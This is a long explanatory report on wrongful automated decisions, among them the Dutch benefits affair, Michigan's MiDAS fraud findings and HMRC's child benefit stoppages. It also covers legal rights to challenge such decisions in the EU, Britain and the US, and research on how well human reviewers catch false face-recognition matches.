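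The Dutch tax office stopped some parents' benefits because they supposedly hadn't answered its requests for information. Many later said they had never received a letter. The finance ministry told NL Times (2026) that people had widely assumed the letter records were incomplete, so the government chose to believe the parents. But government auditors concluded in early 2026 that the records were reliable.

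Palmen rejected NRC's account. The records show that the office sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent replied. Officials could also have wronged a parent in other ways, so a letter in the records doesn't prove that the compensation was a mistake. Her objection is reasonable, and some letters may never have reached the right address. But it doesn't show that few parents were compensated by mistake. She says the only way to find out is to repeat the full assessments, which she has refused to do because it would frighten parents and cause further delay.

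Parents who received compensation can keep it, even if the decision was too generous. But officials now use the letter records when handling objections and court cases, so a parent still fighting a rejection may face evidence that officials did not use against parents assessed earlier.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a computer system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with employers' and could classify a discrepancy as fraud without human involvement.

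The system often sent its questions to an online account that people no longer checked because their benefits had ended. They had about ten days to answer, and the system could treat a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest. The state could collect it from wages and tax refunds, and some people learned of the accusation only when the money was taken.

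Michigan's MiDAS system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state itself, rather than an independent auditor, reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of them, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93% figure covers only the reviewed cases.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) reported separately on about 28,000 cases in which its staff had played some part. It had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed the fraud finding in 6,872, or 47.5% of those reviewed. This error rate was much lower than in cases where staff had played no part.

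If the unreviewed cases were like the reviewed ones, about 13,000 of those 28,000 findings were wrong. The agency had also reviewed about 20,000 fully automated cases, and 93% of those findings were false. Together, that makes roughly 32,000 false findings out of 48,000, or two-thirds. This estimate is rough, but it is probably a better guide to the whole system than the 93% figure.

In 72% of the 6,872 reversals, the agency had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter, which is essentially the mistake behind Robodebt.

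In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and assigned trained staff to investigate instead. By December 2016 it had repaid $5.4 million, which Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, considered small compared with what the state had taken. The fund that received penalties and interest had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million, and state legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the budget. Not all of the fund's money came from false findings, but the state profited from penalties whether or not they were justified.

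### *Bauserman* and the $20 million settlement

A refund doesn't compensate people for being evicted or going bankrupt in the meantime. In September 2015 Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the agency had seized, sued on behalf of people in his position. Michigan argued that he was too late because anyone suing the state had to give notice within six months.

The parties disagreed about when the six months began. If the period began with the fraud notice, people who had never seen the notice could lose their claim before they knew they had one. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the period began when the state actually took the money. Bauserman had therefore filed in time, but another plaintiff, who had lost money earlier, had not.

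The state also argued that it couldn't owe damages for violating its own constitution. The court rejected this argument 4–3 in July 2022. Michigan settled that autumn for $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan, which puts the number of people wrongly flagged at 40,000. An equal split would give each person $500 before legal fees, though a settlement doesn't have to divide the money equally.

The case took seven years, and most of the argument was about whether the claimants could sue. Because of the case, Michigan residents outside the settlement can now seek damages if the state takes their property without a fair process.

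Michigan kept MiDAS for years after it stopped the automatic fraud findings. Bridge Michigan reports that, according to a later audit, the agency removed fraud controls from the system during the pandemic. That protected honest claimants from false accusations but made it easier for others to steal. The state then hired Deloitte to build a replacement for $78 million.

### Missing return flights and similar names

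In 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel records suggested they had left the country for good. The records had many gaps. A family from Northern Ireland might fly out of Belfast for a holiday and come back through Dublin, which left no record of their return. Other people had booked a flight but never boarded it.

The Belfast news site The Detail and The Guardian exposed the problem that October, after parents came forward. HMRC could have caught many of the mistakes by checking payroll records, since a parent with a job in Britain has probably not emigrated, but it had dropped that check to speed up the process. More than half of the families turned out to be entitled to the benefit.

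HMRC apologised, restored the payments and paid the arrears. It also promised to check payroll records first and to give people a month to reply before stopping payments. The families had to prove that they lived in Britain. HMRC didn't routinely compensate them for losses caused by a few weeks without the benefit, though they didn't have to prove those losses.

In the Indian state of Telangana, a system called Samagra Vedika confused people with one another. It links records from about 30 government databases by comparing names, addresses and other details, and officials use it to decide who is too well off for subsidised food. Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, reported in 2024 that Bismillah Bee's family had lost its ration card because the system linked her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, to a car owned by someone named Syed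 Hyder Ali.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.8 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019, though it isn't clear how many of those cancellations this system caused. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards. Of the families whose cases officials had rechecked when the journalists reported, at least 7.5%, or more than 15,000, had been eligible all along. Restoring a family's card doesn't make up for the food they missed while it was cancelled.

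### What made repair fast or slow

| Scheme | How officials found people | What the person had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch €30,000 payment | Parents applied | That the tax office had wronged them |
| Dutch fixed amounts for further losses | Recognised parents applied | Which losses they had suffered |
| Dutch individual calculation | Recognised parents applied | The amount of each loss and that the affair had caused it |
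| Dutch rent and healthcare benefits | Officials searched their own records | Nothing |
| Michigan refunds | The agency reviewed its own fraud findings | Usually nothing more |
| British child benefit | HMRC knew whose payments it had stopped | That they still lived in Britain |

Michigan had a list of its fraud findings and could review them without waiting for people to apply. The Dutch tax office also knew whom it had asked for money, but many of those demands were justified. Its records often didn't show whether an official had been unfair, so it relied on parents to come forward and describe what had happened.

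The Dutch government found some victims itself. Officials had wrongly accused some recipients of rent, healthcare and child benefits of intent or gross negligence, and the records showed who had been given that label. By early 2026, about 4,800 of them had received compensation without applying. The payments began only in 2025, so the records did not help these victims until officials decided to use them.

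The last Dutch route for further losses, the individual calculation, opened in summer 2026. It is for parents whose losses exceed the fixed amounts, and they must show how much they lost and that the benefits affair caused it. This is a reasonable requirement for a claim worth hundreds of thousands of euros, but it is difficult to meet for someone who lost a business ten years ago and threw away the accounts.

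Dutch law lets people demand a penalty payment when the government misses a deadline. By the end of 2025, the repair authority had paid €59 million in these penalties, and judges had upheld more than 18,700 complaints about late decisions. The Council of State concluded in June 2026 that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. Palmen agreed that the system had never had the capacity to help so many parents on time.

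## What legal rights are there to challenge an automated decision?

The Dutch parents and the Michigan claimants got money back through inquiries, lawsuits and special schemes that took years. Some countries also have permanent laws that let anyone question a computer's decision. The EU's laws are the broadest, but the strongest one applies only when software decides without real human involvement. The United States has no such general right, but it has procedures for a few areas, such as credit reports and travel watchlists.

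### Asking for the data in Europe

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to make a subject access request to an organisation that holds their data. They don't have to give a reason, and the first copy is free. The organisation has a month to answer and can take another two if the request is complicated. If it refuses or sends too little, the person can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court.

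For a shopper, the right of access to personal data is often the most useful. Ian Clayton used the British version to learn that someone had linked him to a theft at Home Bargains. A person who finds a false entry can demand its correction and sometimes its deletion, with the same one-month deadline as for an access request.

An access request doesn't stop an organisation from using inaccurate data. Under Article 18 of the GDPR, however, people who dispute the accuracy of their data can require the organisation to stop using it while it checks. A wrongly listed shopper in France, for example, could ask a supermarket chain to suspend the entry until staff had watched the footage. An organisation can still use the data to protect someone else's rights, and a shop might rely on this exception to protect its staff.

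### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect someone in a similarly serious way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* explains that an organisation may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary or the law authorises them. Even then, the person should be able to give their side, contest the result and get a human to intervene.

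A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was false. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

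The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the borrower couldn't get an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't owe her one and the bank generally wouldn't know how the score worked. The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

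A shopper could make a similar argument about a face match, because the supplier sends the alert and the store relies on it to throw somebody out. But the SCHUFA ruling depended on banks almost always following the score. In the New Zealand supermarket trial, staff didn't confirm 31% of alerts, and a store with similar records could argue that its staff don't simply follow the alerts. The shopper would also have to show that the ejection had a serious enough effect. A ban from every supermarket in town might qualify, but one lost purchase probably wouldn't.

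False debts fit Article 22 better. Robodebt's automatic debts, for example, had legal effects and involved no human decision. A European government could still authorise such a system by law, and the GDPR's preamble mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a possible reason. But the CJEU held that such a law must contain safeguards, including measures to minimise errors and a right to challenge the decision and have a human intervene.

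The agency must also be able to show that it complies with the GDPR's principles, including accuracy. A benefit recipient could therefore argue that an average isn't an accurate record of what she earned in a particular fortnight, and that the agency has to prove otherwise, whereas Robodebt put the burden of proof on recipients. The agency would have a month to tell her what it had done about her request for human intervention. Article 22 doesn't stop it from collecting the debt in the meantime, so she might also need to invoke Article 18 or get an order from a national court.

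The Dutch risk model is a harder case because it only chose which parents officials would check, and a check may not be a serious enough effect for these rights to apply.

### What the company has to explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating. Dun & Bradstreet objected that this was a trade secret, but lost in court in October 2019. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the company had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was good. The city of Vienna refused her request to enforce the judgment, although she had received no further information.

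The CJEU ruled that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain in plain and concise terms which of their data it used and how it reached the result. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

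This route can also be slow. The ruling in CK's case came in February 2025, more than five years after she had won, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

For a face match, a comparable explanation might cover which two pictures the software compared, how close the score was to the threshold and whether a clearer image would have changed the result. But this right to an explanation is tied to Article 22 decisions. If a guard's check means the decision wasn't solely automated, the shopper can see the data but may not be entitled to an explanation of how the software used it.

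*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) argues that people can understand a decision without being able to check it. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73, for example, can't tell whether the score is right. Stewart proposes letting people rerun the decision with different inputs to see whether the outcome changes. The CJEU's suggestion comes close to this, but the company would choose which changes to describe.

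In the 168 legal disputes Stewart collected, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 finished cases, while those who obtained none won one of 11. The gap probably exaggerates how much evidence helps, because people with stronger cases may find it easier to get. In borderline cases, Stewart also counted people as having partial access to evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system.

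### Separate rules for the police

When police forces investigate crimes, Directive 2016/680 applies instead of the GDPR, and each EU country implements it in its own legislation. The directive also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and it guarantees human intervention where national law allows such decisions. People can ask the police for their data, but the directive doesn't give them the explanation that CK won. Countries can let the police withhold data if disclosure would obstruct an investigation, in which case the person can ask the data protection authority to check the file for them.

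The word "solely" would be a bigger obstacle for someone arrested after a false match. Several people would probably have approved the arrest, as in the American cases, so European police could argue that the decision was not based solely on the software. A defence lawyer could reply, citing SCHUFA, that everyone simply relied on the match. But a court would have to extend a ruling about credit scores to a different law, and the suspect might be in custody while it decided.

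### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system, even if a person has the final say. High-risk systems include those that identify people remotely by their faces and those that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

A person can ask the organisation that used an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. A shopper who met these conditions could ask the shop for an explanation without first working out whether the shop or its supplier had made the mistake.

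People probably can't use this right in practice until 2 December 2027. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't postpone Article 86 beyond the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed most of the rules on high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready. These include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms. Until those rules apply, a company can argue that its system isn't yet high-risk, so Article 86 doesn't cover it.

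Some systems may stay outside the rules for longer. According to the European Union's explanation of the grace period, a manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without new obligations as long as the design doesn't change. Shops could therefore still install older camera systems in 2028, and a court might have to decide whether the shops' customers can demand an explanation.

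Article 86 of the EU AI Act sets no deadline for providing the explanation, doesn't suspend the decision and doesn't give anyone a right to have it changed. It might not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because the Act's preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and dividing an annual income by 26 is such a rule.

### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three justifications for most of these decisions, but they must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

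The stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify people. A supermarket would therefore struggle to justify a door that locks automatically when a camera recognises someone on a watchlist. It can avoid the restriction by having a manager decide whether to lock the door, provided the manager's involvement is meaningful.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". Assessing this must include considering how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*. If a manager barely glanced at the alert before throwing a shopper out, the shopper might be able to argue that the decision was solely automated. British courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU made it after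 Britain left the EU.

The new rules would be more useful to families like those whose child benefit HMRC stopped. If no official had meaningfully considered their case, they could ask for someone to do so. But the Act doesn't require HMRC to restore the payments during the review or to finish it by a deadline. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to give people a way to make data protection complaints, and they must acknowledge each one within 30 days. Someone who gets no satisfactory answer can go to the ICO or to court.

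Similar rules apply to British police. They can make a solely automated decision without telling the person if, for example, this is necessary to protect an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A wrongly arrested person would gain little from this review, because officers already decide whom to arrest.

### Disputing an American credit report

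The most developed American procedure comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which also covers background checks on tenants and job applicants.

1. A lender, landlord or employer who turns someone down because of a report must tell them and name the agency that supplied it. The person has 60 days to request a free copy.
2. The person disputes the entry with the agency, which has five business days to notify whoever supplied the information.
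3. The agency must finish investigating within 30 days of receiving the dispute. It can take up to 15 more if the person sends further information during that time.
4. If the entry is wrong, or the agency can't verify it, the agency must correct or delete it.
5. If the agency keeps the entry, the person can add a short statement to the file. They can also sue if the agency failed to follow the law.

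The fourth step is the most valuable because it makes missing evidence count in the person's favour, whereas Robodebt counted it against them. The weakness is that a debt collector may "verify" a debt just by checking that its own records still show it.

The entry usually stays on the report during the investigation, so a lender can still see it. Job applicants have somewhat more protection, since an employer must give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it.

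This procedure can help with a false government debt if the agency reports it to a credit bureau. In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people can sue federal agencies under the Act. Reginald Kirtz said the department had reported his loan as overdue after he repaid it. The procedure can't get anyone out of jail, but it could help them find work afterwards if a background check lists the arrest but not that prosecutors dropped the charges.

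### Labelled as possible terrorists

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in Dublin, California. The dealer's credit check came back with a warning that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A salesman refused to sell him the car, and his wife bought it in her own name.

The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names. It didn't check dates of birth or anything else that would have separated Ramirez from the people on the list. A federal appeals court had already ruled against TransUnion over the same product in 2010, in a case brought by Sandra Cortez.

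Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. The company sent it without the warning. In a separate letter, it told him his name was a potential match but didn't explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday in Mexico and sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters. A jury awarded each of them about $7,337, or just over $60 million in total. An appeals court reduced the total to around $40 million.

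In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that most of the 8,185 class members couldn't sue for damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the period in question, which the court compared to defamation. It had kept the warnings about the other 6,332 in its own files, which the majority compared to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. On the claims about the confusing letters TransUnion had mailed to class members, only Ramirez had shown that he was harmed.

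Under the ruling, someone who finds a false terrorist warning in their file can dispute it, but generally can't win damages in federal court until a business has seen it. They might still get a court order if they can show that disclosure is imminent, and state courts don't have to apply the same rule on who may sue. Justice Clarence Thomas noted in dissent that TransUnion couldn't confirm that any alert it had sold was accurate.

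### Clearing a name at the airport

Travellers repeatedly stopped by airlines or border officers can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program. They describe what happened and send proof of identity, and the agencies responsible check their records. The programme has no binding deadline, and travellers may still be stopped while their applications are pending.

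Homeland Security says that the great majority of people who apply for redress have no connection to the terrorist watchlist. Many have a name similar to that of someone on the list. They can receive a redress number to enter when they book a flight, which helps the screening system tell the two people apart. This is an unusually good remedy for a match error because the listed person's entry can stay in place. Shops could offer something similar to customers who resemble a listed thief, though they would have to store innocent customers' faces.

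The programme is less helpful to people who are on the list themselves. The final letter usually neither confirms nor denies that they are listed. Since 2015, US citizens and permanent residents denied boarding because of the No Fly List have been able to learn that they are on it and sometimes get an unclassified summary of the reasons. They can respond before the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. They then have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

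The government has also tried to end lawsuits by taking people off the list, much as Australia cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously refused to dismiss an American's case on that basis. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it had at the time, but that didn't show it wouldn't do the same thing again.

### Benefit hearings and state laws

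Americans have a constitutional right to a fair process when the government takes their property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off someone's welfare payments. This is one of the few rules that prevent the harm while the person contests the decision. But in 1976 the court allowed the government to stop disability payments before holding a full hearing.

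California's privacy regulator has written rules for businesses that let software replace, or largely replace, human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the parts on automated decisions. Businesses will have to notify people beforehand and explain, on request, how the software reached a decision about them. They have 45 days to answer such a request and can take another 45. People can also opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets them appeal to a human with the power to change the result. The rules don't cover police, welfare agencies or a shop's decision to eject a customer.

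Colorado's 2024 AI act would let people correct false data behind an unfavourable decision and appeal to a human if technically feasible. It covers essential government services as well as jobs, loans and housing, but puts the duties on those "doing business" in the state, a phrase that fits a company better than a welfare agency. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to improve it, and in 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The 2024 text was likely to change, so anyone hoping to use these rights would need to check the current law.

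### Which rights would have helped?

None of these routes would have prevented the American arrests after false face matches. Even a one-month deadline is too slow for someone in jail, and a right to human involvement adds little when several people have already approved the arrest. The table shows what each route could do for people in similar situations where the law applies.

| Route | Deadline for an answer | Is the harm paused? | Person arrested | Shopper ejected | Person with a false debt |
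|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR access and correction | One month, or three if complicated | Sometimes, while accuracy is in dispute | No, police have separate rules | Yes, if there is a false entry | Yes |
| GDPR Article 22 | One month, or three if complicated | No | No, police have separate rules | Doubtful if staff checked the alert | Yes, if no official was really involved |
| AI Act Article 86, probably usable from December 2027 | None | No | Explanation only, and the law may restrict it | Explanation only | Explanation only, if the software counts as AI |
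| British rules on automated decisions | None for the human review | No | Very little | Doubtful if staff checked the alert | Yes, if no official was really involved |
| US credit report dispute | 30 days, or up to 45 | Usually not | Only with later background checks | Probably not | Yes, if it is on a credit report |
| US watchlist redress | None | No | No | No | No |
| US constitutional right to a hearing | Depends on the benefit | Yes for welfare, not for every benefit | No help against a false match before arrest | No | Yes, if the government takes money or benefits |
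| California's rules | 45 days, or 90 with an extension | No | No | No | No, if a public agency raised it |

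## Does human review catch the errors?

Police forces, shops and legislators mostly address the risk of a false match by having a person check it. According to Merino and colleagues, guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents American police chiefs, call this check "arguably the most important" step in a face search. Yet human reviewers approved the matches that led to the arrests of Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. In experiments, people catch many of the software's mistakes, but they miss more when the wrong face is a close look-alike or when they already know the software's result.

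### Picking a face from a list of look-alikes

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, imitated the fraud check at the Australian Passport Office. They searched a database of more than a million passport photographs for faces similar to an applicant's and showed participants the top eight. In half of the trials, they swapped one of the eight for an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that nobody matched.

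The 48 untrained participants got 47.6% right. The 24 passport officers, who checked such lists in their daily work, got 48.1%, and those with longer service did no better. Someone who always answered "nobody" would have scored 50%.

Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in suspected fraud cases, scored 69.1%. They missed the applicant as often as everyone else but picked fewer wrong people, which matters more for preventing misidentification. The group was small, though, and the experiment couldn't show whether training had made them better or whether people already good at comparing faces had ended up in the job. Scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so an employer might gain more by testing people before giving them this work than by relying on experience.

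The task is hard because the reviewer has to find differences among the faces that the software judged most similar to the person in the probe image. A random stranger usually differs from that person in some obvious way, such as age or face shape, but the software has already discarded those people. White and colleagues suggest that this is why their participants did worse than people in an older experiment, who had a 30% error rate with non-matching faces that researchers had chosen from a much smaller collection.

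A larger database makes the problem worse. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, 104 students learned a man's face and then looked for him among six photographs. When he was absent, the closest look-alike from a police photo database took his place. Students picked the look-alike in 8% of lineups when the database held 500 images, 9% when it held 5,000 and 20% when it held about 24,000. The students worked from memory, as a witness does, whereas a reviewer can see both pictures. But police databases can hold millions of images, so a reviewer may face much closer look-alikes.

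The same paper summarises two studies of professional reviewers. In one, more accurate algorithms made the job harder because the wrong faces they listed were more convincing. In the other, examiners given longer lists made more false identifications and found fewer true matches. The longest list in that study had 100 faces, while the Michigan analyst who chose Robert Williams had a list of 243.

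### False matches from current algorithms

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested people on mistakes made by four current commercial algorithms. Each of 801 untrained volunteers saw nine image pairs of different people that one algorithm had scored as similar, mixed with three pairs that showed the same person. They could take as long as they wanted, and nobody told them what the algorithm had concluded.

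The volunteers mistook two strangers for the same person in 8.5% of the pairs that would pass only a loose threshold, at which the algorithm wrongly matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. They made this mistake in 21% of the most similar pairs, which would pass a stricter threshold with an error rate between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

Even untrained people caught about four in five of the most convincing errors, which is the best evidence that a human check is worth having. But part of their success came from caution, since they also rejected a third of the true matches.

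A strict threshold is still better overall. Suppose a system compares a million pairs of strangers. At an error rate of one in 1,000, it produces 1,000 false matches, and reviewers would miss about 90 of them at the rates in the experiment. At one in 100,000, it produces 10, and reviewers would miss about two. But the reviewers catch 91% of the errors in the first case and 79% in the second, so an organisation that tightens its threshold shouldn't expect its staff to catch as large a share of the errors as before.

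At the strict setting, the volunteers' error rate also varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. The photographs were all sharp, taken from the front, and of only about 2,100 people, so a reviewer working with a blurred picture and a national database would probably do worse.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion over other evidence. Edakoth and colleagues avoided it by hiding the algorithm's verdict. In practice, a shop manager who receives an alert knows that the computer has found a match.

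Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how knowing an earlier decision affects people's judgement of whether two faces match. They recruited 376 volunteers and analysed the answers of 343, who each judged 12 pairs of faces. Some saw only the faces. Others also saw a label giving a decision supposedly already made by a person or a computer, which the researchers varied regardless of whether the faces matched.

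| Label on the pair | Accepted two strangers as the same person | Recognised a true match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance people wanted before answering "same", but didn't make them significantly worse at seeing differences between faces. A reviewer can therefore look carefully at both pictures and still be biased, and telling reviewers to concentrate may not help.

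Volunteers followed the labels just as much when they thought another person had made the decision. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, participants tended to agree with a fictional "super-recogniser", someone with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, and their own skill at recognising faces didn't protect them from this bias. This is a problem for any procedure in which a second reviewer knows what the first decided. Three people at the Detroit police approved the match with Woodruff, but if each knew the previous person's choice, their approvals provided much less assurance than three independent checks would have.

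In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 participants first judged 78 pairs of faces on their own, then saw a simulated system's answers and could change theirs. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 79%, but the system's answers alone would have scored 92%, so participants must have overruled many correct ones.

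On the few pairs that the system got wrong, its advice reduced people's accuracy by about a third if they had seen the faces for ten seconds, and by nearly half if they had seen them for two or five. There were too few of these pairs to show that the time limit caused the difference. Participants changed 33% of their guesses on these pairs to the system's wrong answer, compared with 7% of the answers they had been certain of. The photographs had disappeared by then, which probably made the advice harder to resist. But in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people often failed to correct a system even on pairs that are normally easy.

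What an employer tells staff about a system's accuracy can also affect how well they catch its errors. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, showed 94 people the predictions of an algorithm that was right about 93% of the time, but described it as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Wrong predictions misled people more when they had been told it was 95% accurate. A shop that tells managers its cameras are 99.98% accurate may therefore make them worse at catching mistakes. Understating the accuracy isn't a simple solution, because people who were told 70% made less use of the correct predictions.

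Other information on the screen can mislead reviewers too. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare a suspect with three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. Each candidate had a randomly assigned description: one had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time and one had served in the military. Of the 84 participants who picked somebody, 51% chose the man with the supposed record of similar crimes. In a separate task, randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 changed how similar the faces seemed but not whom people chose. The experiment suggests that a reviewer shouldn't see a candidate's criminal record before comparing the faces. It doesn't prove that a record is more misleading than a score, because the two tasks used different faces.

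### Training and supervision in police forces

The ICO has audited how British police forces govern their use of the technology. Its first audit, of South Wales and Gwent, found that trained staff oversaw the results and that the forces left no decision to software alone (ICO, 2025). The audit gave a high level of assurance that the forces' procedures complied with data protection law.

The ICO's report on all five audited forces, published in August 2026, was less favourable. It made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* says the regulator wanted clearer senior oversight, better training and staff who understood their roles. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that compliance was better for live cameras than for retrospective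 searches. Close look-alikes are most likely in retrospective searches because these cover much larger databases.

The audits examined governance and the handling of personal data. A force could do well in an audit without knowing how many false matches its reviewers catch. It could find out by adding test cases to their work. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to candidate lists, and Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people known to be innocent, such as someone who died before the crime.

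American agencies have had more basic gaps in training. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training, and that untrained staff at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

### Can a human check make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the result instead of the officials who bought the software or the company that sold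 it.

The experiments support part of his argument. Automation bias is real, and people working with an accurate system usually do worse than the system alone. Blame also often shifts as he describes. Sainsbury's, for example, presented its managers' review as a safeguard after two managers had ejected the wrong customer.

But review that caught four in five false matches was still useful. Defenders of human review can argue that it fails when the reviewer has only the two pictures the software supplied, a few seconds to look and no real power to reject the match. A detective who checks a suspect's bank records before requesting a warrant has evidence beyond the pictures, and in the known wrongful arrests such a check would often have been enough to rule the suspect out.

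Green's proposal partly answers this reply. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both for public approval before they start. If review works only under certain conditions, it is reasonable to make the agency prove that it can provide them. Many agencies won't want to provide them, because careful checking takes up the staff time that the software was supposed to save.

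### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which searches the school's camera footage, flagged his crisp packet as a weapon. The school district's security staff looked at the alert, saw no gun and cancelled it. The principal didn't know about the cancellation and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

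Omnilert said the process had worked as intended. The reviewers had done their job, but their decision didn't stop the people who were about to act on the alert. A cancellation should go to everyone who received the alert, and anyone who passes an alert on should first have to check whether it has been cancelled.

A reviewer also needs the power to stop what has already started, which the detective in Woodruff's case lacked.

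### When review helps

Reviewers do best when they judge the faces independently of the software. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which combining the separate judgements of one trained examiner and an algorithm gave perfect accuracy on the test. Kokje and colleagues let 80 people choose when to see the software's answer. They asked for it in 27% of trials, and overall accuracy stayed about the same. Hua and colleagues' participants answered before seeing the software's answer but could then change their minds, and many changed a right answer to a wrong one. It is probably safer to record the reviewer's first answer and have somebody else compare it with the software's.

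Once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, two qualified people will have to verify a remote face identification separately before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for the police. The second check will be much less useful if the person doing it sees the first person's answer.

Evidence independent of the image helps catch errors more than reviewing the image again. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 requires police to have such evidence before they put someone found through face recognition in a lineup. Detroit's settlement has a similar requirement.

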